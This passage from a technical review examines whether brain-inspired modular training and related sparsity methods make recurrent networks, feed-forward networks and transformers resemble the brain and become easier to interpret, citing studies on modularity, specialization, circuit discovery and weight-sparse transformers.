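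Geometry did make the networks' activity resemble brain activity. Beyh and colleagues took the five main patterns of activity in each network and measured how much of the variation in people's brain scans these patterns explained, compared with random patterns. The scans came from 100 people doing a different memory task. Only the spatial networks did better than chance. When Beyh and colleagues scrambled the map of the cortex but kept nearby regions similar, the spatial networks still beat chance, but by less than with the true map. So the resemblance comes partly from smoothness in space and partly from the actual arrangement of regions.

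This is weaker support for BIMT than it may sound, because the geometric term rewards a correlation between the recurrent weights and the closeness of regions and does not directly penalize length. A few long connections can survive with little penalty if the overall pattern is right. The networks first came to match the brain's geometry closely, then moved partly away from it, growing longer connections as they mastered the task. A network's final layout may not show such changes, which is a reason to measure BIMT networks during training as well.

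### Modules without a wiring cost

Modules can arise from noise as well as from a wiring cost. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained feed-forward networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input, and added random noise to the neurons' activities. (Fiete is also an author of *Growing Brains*.) The connections separated into four groups when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, but the networks mixed the four inputs together when the noise had the same size everywhere.

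Averaged over the noise, the extra error from one layer is proportional to the sum of

W_ij² |h_j|^α

over its outgoing connections, where h_j is the activity of the sending neuron and α sets how fast the noise grows. At α = 0 the activity drops out, leaving an ordinary penalty on squared weights. One can mix the inputs and unmix them later without raising this penalty, so it gives no reason to keep them apart. At α = 1 or 2, the penalty also depends on which neurons are active and how strongly. Qian and colleagues used it directly, with no noise, and the four groups still appeared. They needed enough data, though, and the amount required grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

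The data can also determine whether neurons specialize. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not independence, drives modularity in biologically inspired representations*, asked when a neuron should encode one variable and when it should mix two, if activity uses energy and can't fall below zero. Take two uncorrelated variables that each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes one of them needs a constant boost of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, and the boost uses energy equal to its square. Two separate neurons use 1² + 1² = 2. A neuron that adds both variables needs a boost of 2 if they ever reach −1 together, and uses 4. If their sum never falls below −1.2, a boost of 1.2 is enough, and the mixed neuron uses only 1.44. The remaining energy use is the same either way, so mixing uses less energy overall in that case.

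The result therefore depends on which combinations occur, including rare ones. Dorrell and colleagues proved a general version for simple linear networks and found the same tendency in nonlinear RNNs. They call a network modular if each neuron encodes a single variable, regardless of where the neurons sit or whether they connect. BIMT does not penalize activity, so the theory does not apply to it directly. The theory does suggest training BIMT networks on the same tasks while leaving out some combinations of directions on the two input rings. If the patches changed, both the task data and the wiring cost would be shaping the modules.

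## Whether such networks are easier to interpret

Liu and colleagues end their abstract by writing that BIMT "holds promise" for making neural networks easier to interpret. *Growing Brains* goes little further. It does not work out any circuits, which are small parts of a network that each carry out an identifiable piece of its computation.

Training with a wiring cost makes a network easier to interpret only if people can see the modules, each module does a distinct job, and knowing those jobs explains how the network computes its answers. The method must also work on networks that people have a reason to interpret, and a 400-neuron model of laboratory tasks may not be one.

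### Seeing the modules

The best evidence that BIMT makes structure visible comes from the feed-forward networks in *Seeing is Believing*. Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained one of them to compute two formulas from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The formulas share no inputs, and the trained network split into two separate strands, one for each formula. Someone who had never seen the formulas could tell from the diagram that the problem has two independent parts.

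So few connections survived that Liu, Gan and Tegmark could also read off the arithmetic. The network squares a number by using

x² ≈ 1.84σ(1.53x) − 1.33x

where σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the activation function. Near zero, σ(x) is about x/2 + x²/4, so its curved part supplies the square and the last term cancels most of the straight part. The approximation is rough, giving 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, but it is a real explanation of how the network does this piece of its work.

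The modules are just as easy to see in a network trained on addition modulo 59, where numbers wrap around at 59, so that 40 + 30 = 11. This network represents each number by 32 learned values and passes the values for the two numbers being added through two hidden layers. BIMT produced three parallel modules. In two of them, the learned values arrange the 59 numbers in a circle, and in the third they form a three-dimensional bow tie. The whole network was 100% accurate, and removing one module reduced accuracy to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module.

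Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting, and note that networks trained from other random starting points usually had an odd number of modules. But if three voters agree and one leaves, the other two still win, so removing a module should have done little harm. The modules may instead add up partial evidence. Suppose a circular module scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number that sets the order around the circle. The correct answer scores 1, but its two neighbours on the circle score 0.994, so a small error could change which answer scores highest. A module with a different k has different neighbours, so adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out more. Earlier researchers had found similar trigonometry in networks trained on modular addition. The diagram clearly shows the three modules but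 not how they combine.

A visible pattern can also suggest the wrong explanation. Another network learned to combine permutations of four objects and ended up with nine active embedding neurons. Mathematicians can represent these permutations by 3 × 3 matrices, which also have nine entries, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark present the match as agreement with theory. In an appendix, they tried to convert the matrices into the learned values with a linear transformation. In each of 100 attempts, the best fit left a relative error of 0.56, where zero would be perfect. One neuron did have a simple meaning, since it was positive for even permutations and negative for odd ones.

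These networks performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and on the other classification tasks it stayed at 100%. On the three formula-fitting tasks, the error rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though it remained small.

The layout is less stable. Liu, Gan and Tegmark repeated the modular addition experiment after adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights. The modules stayed in mostly the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output changed considerably. Different random starting points changed the layout more, although some small wiring patterns recurred. A diagram of one network therefore doesn't reliably show what the task requires, unless the same features appear in other runs.

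An RNN is also harder to read from a diagram. With 100 active neurons, it can have up to 10,000 recurrent connections, and signals pass through them repeatedly, so the diagram does not show the order of the steps. In *Growing Brains*, the patches appear once the neurons are coloured by functional cluster. The neurons of an L1 network can be coloured in the same way. BIMT puts neurons of the same colour together, which makes the picture easier to read, but the information about function comes from task variance.

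### Do the modules have distinct jobs?

Even a well-separated module does not necessarily specialize. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built RNNs from two densely connected modules of 25 neurons each, with fewer connections between the modules. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The modules could divide this task by each recognizing its own digit and sending the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

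Béna and Goodman measured how separate the modules were by

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

where p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. Q is 0 when all of them exist and approaches 0.5 as they disappear. To measure specialization, they trained another network to read each digit from each module's activity, and they checked the result with two other measures, one of which involved removing modules. Even with Q above 0.4, which counts as very modular, specialization was weak. It rose sharply only near the maximum. At Q = 0.4, p is one ninth, which still leaves about 69 connections in each direction to carry a single bit of information.

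Béna and Goodman found that specialization was stronger when the modules were small or had few connections between them. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, and when both modules received both digits. In *Growing Brains*, BIMT leaves few active neurons, which should encourage specialization, but every hidden neuron can receive every input, which should discourage it. Béna and Goodman also found that specialization can change during a trial, for example by dropping as soon as the modules start to communicate. Task variance averages over the whole trial, so it would not show such changes.

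*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) tested image classifiers trained with a penalty on the weights that concentrated connections inside four predefined groups of neurons. It measured how much information the most active group gave about the image's class, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. The score was 0.049 with the penalty and 0.036 in an ordinary network. The paper's own method scored 0.649. It activates only the group that responds most strongly to each image, and trains the network to choose decisively among the groups while using them all equally. This training objective is close to the score, so the comparison favours the paper's method.

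When they removed groups instead, the weight penalty looked better. In one layer, removing a group reduced accuracy by an average of 37.4 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it and 15.5 points on the others. This difference of 21.9 points was about twice that for their own method or the ordinary network. However, the classes were divided unevenly, over the equivalent of about 2.5 groups rather than four. Modules made by a weight penalty can therefore have distinct effects that barely show up in a measure based on activity.

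Neither experiment used a distance penalty. Soligo and colleagues used one in networks that learned grid-world games by trial and error, and found modules with clear functions. In one game, an agent moves through a small three-dimensional grid towards a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. BIMT's swaps also rearranged the inputs and outputs, so the coordinates for each axis ended up near the actions that move the agent along that axis. An algorithm then divided each network into modules.

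Soligo and colleagues tested what the modules did by editing the modules' parameters. They tried to disable one module by setting all its parameters to −50, which reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for another game, the same edit to a different module reduced up and down moves by 95%. Reversing the signs of that module's parameters made the agent move the wrong way, and the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves went from 37:1 to 1:103. The modules' functions were less clearly separated in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling the two modules reduced moves along their respective axes by 91% and 42%.

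This is good evidence that BIMT can produce modules with distinct jobs, at least when the task divides as neatly as movement along separate axes. The 20-Cog-tasks overlap more, since many of them need the same memory. Performance also dropped at the penalty strength where the modules appeared. Average returns fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two games with obstacles, but by only 0.8% in a game about reaching the correct key.

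The same study found a practical use for a readable network. A sparse network trained to play Pong had kept strong connections to the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a good substitute for the ball's, but a player that relies on this could fail against an opponent with a different strategy. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network, which then performed only slightly worse. Other researchers had already noticed the flaw using different methods. The Pong network had only one module, so this benefit came from sparsity rather than modularity.

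### From modules to an explanation

Knowing that a module controls vertical movement does not explain how it does so. Nainani tested whether BIMT makes circuits easier to find automatically in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The method, activation patching, compares two inputs that differ in one important respect, such as an 8, which has closed loops, and a 3, which has none. One runs the network on both images and records the neurons' activities, then runs it on the 3 again with a single neuron set to the activity it had for the 8. If this moves the output towards the one for the 8, that neuron probably helps to distinguish the two digits. One repeats this for every neuron and keeps the most influential ones as the circuit.

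Nainani looked for one circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines. In the table, the output gap measures how far the circuit's output is from the full network's, so lower is better. A sparsity of 1 would mean the circuit had no connections.

| Circuit | Training | Output gap | Sparsity | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 93.8 |
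| Circles | L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 94.3 |
| Circles | No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 95.4 |
| Straight lines | BIMT | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 | 84.5 |
| Straight lines | L1 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 | 86.1 |
| Straight lines | No penalty | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 | 86.5 |

BIMT's clearest advantage over L1 is that its circuits have only about a third as many connections. Its circle circuit also matched the full network more closely, but for straight lines the two methods' intervals overlap almost completely. The search was only 0.6% faster for circles and 1.8% faster for lines, a very small gain given the extra training time and memory that swaps required. The intervals come from resampling the test images with one trained network per method, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

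Nainani did not work out how any of these circuits recognises a circle. A smaller circuit may not be easier to understand. If a penalty leaves a network with too few neurons, each neuron may have to respond to several unrelated things. Nainani calls this the biggest threat to the method.

A much fuller explanation of RNNs trained on cognitive tasks already exists, and it did not require a wiring cost. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained networks on 15 tasks much like the 20-Cog-tasks and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that do not change while the inputs stay constant.

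One of the tasks is to remember a direction and report it after a delay. During the delay, the network has a ring of fixed points, each storing a different direction. The output weights do not turn activity on the ring into a response yet, so the network stores the direction without reporting it. When the fixation signal turns off, the ring rotates into a position where they do, and the network responds. In the anti version of the task, the task label steers activity towards a different fixed point while the stimulus is on. The network then uses the same ring to store and report the opposite direction.

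Driscoll and colleagues also grouped neurons by task variance, but calculated it separately for each period of a trial. Silencing the group active during delayed responses impaired the tasks that needed such a response, because it stopped most of the ring's rotation. Silencing a group involved in reversing directions barely changed the fixed points in the ordinary memory task. The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and in two cases Driscoll and colleagues silenced two neighbouring groups together.

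The explanation also led to a correct prediction about learning. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on one task that required reversing a direction and another that required remembering a direction. They then froze everything except the input weights for a new task label and trained the network on a task that required both. It learned about as quickly as a network that had already practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not practised reversing learned much more slowly or failed. Functional modules can therefore support new combinations of old subtasks without any spatial order, although this does not show whether anatomical modules would last longer.

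Spatial order would not reveal every module either. Driscoll and colleagues' tanh networks, like those of Saha and colleagues, had modules that shared neurons, so rearranging the neurons on a grid cannot separate these modules into distinct patches.

### Larger networks

Liu, Gan and Tegmark tried BIMT on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It had just two layers and learned to infer a single unknown number from one example. They left open whether BIMT would work on language models, and whether one could use it to fine-tune an existing model.

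The closest test on language models uses sparsity without any spatial layout. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks while every other part of the model was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired the model's performance on that circuit's task.

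In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that shows where a quotation mark is and another that shows whether it is single or double. A later attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

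Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The complete model and ordinary models of similar ability both made these mistakes. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence of understanding a circuit than drawing a simple diagram of it.

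Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose circuits that seemed simple. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. The team found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. It has some early results on linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model.

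*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from circuits to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers had an understandable role of their own, far more than in ordinary models. This supports encouraging sparsity, which BIMT and L1 regularization both do, but it is not evidence that penalizing distance would help further, because the sparse transformers were trained without a distance penalty.

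Anthropic's interpretability team is one of the groups that might use such methods. It has moved away from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely and towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).
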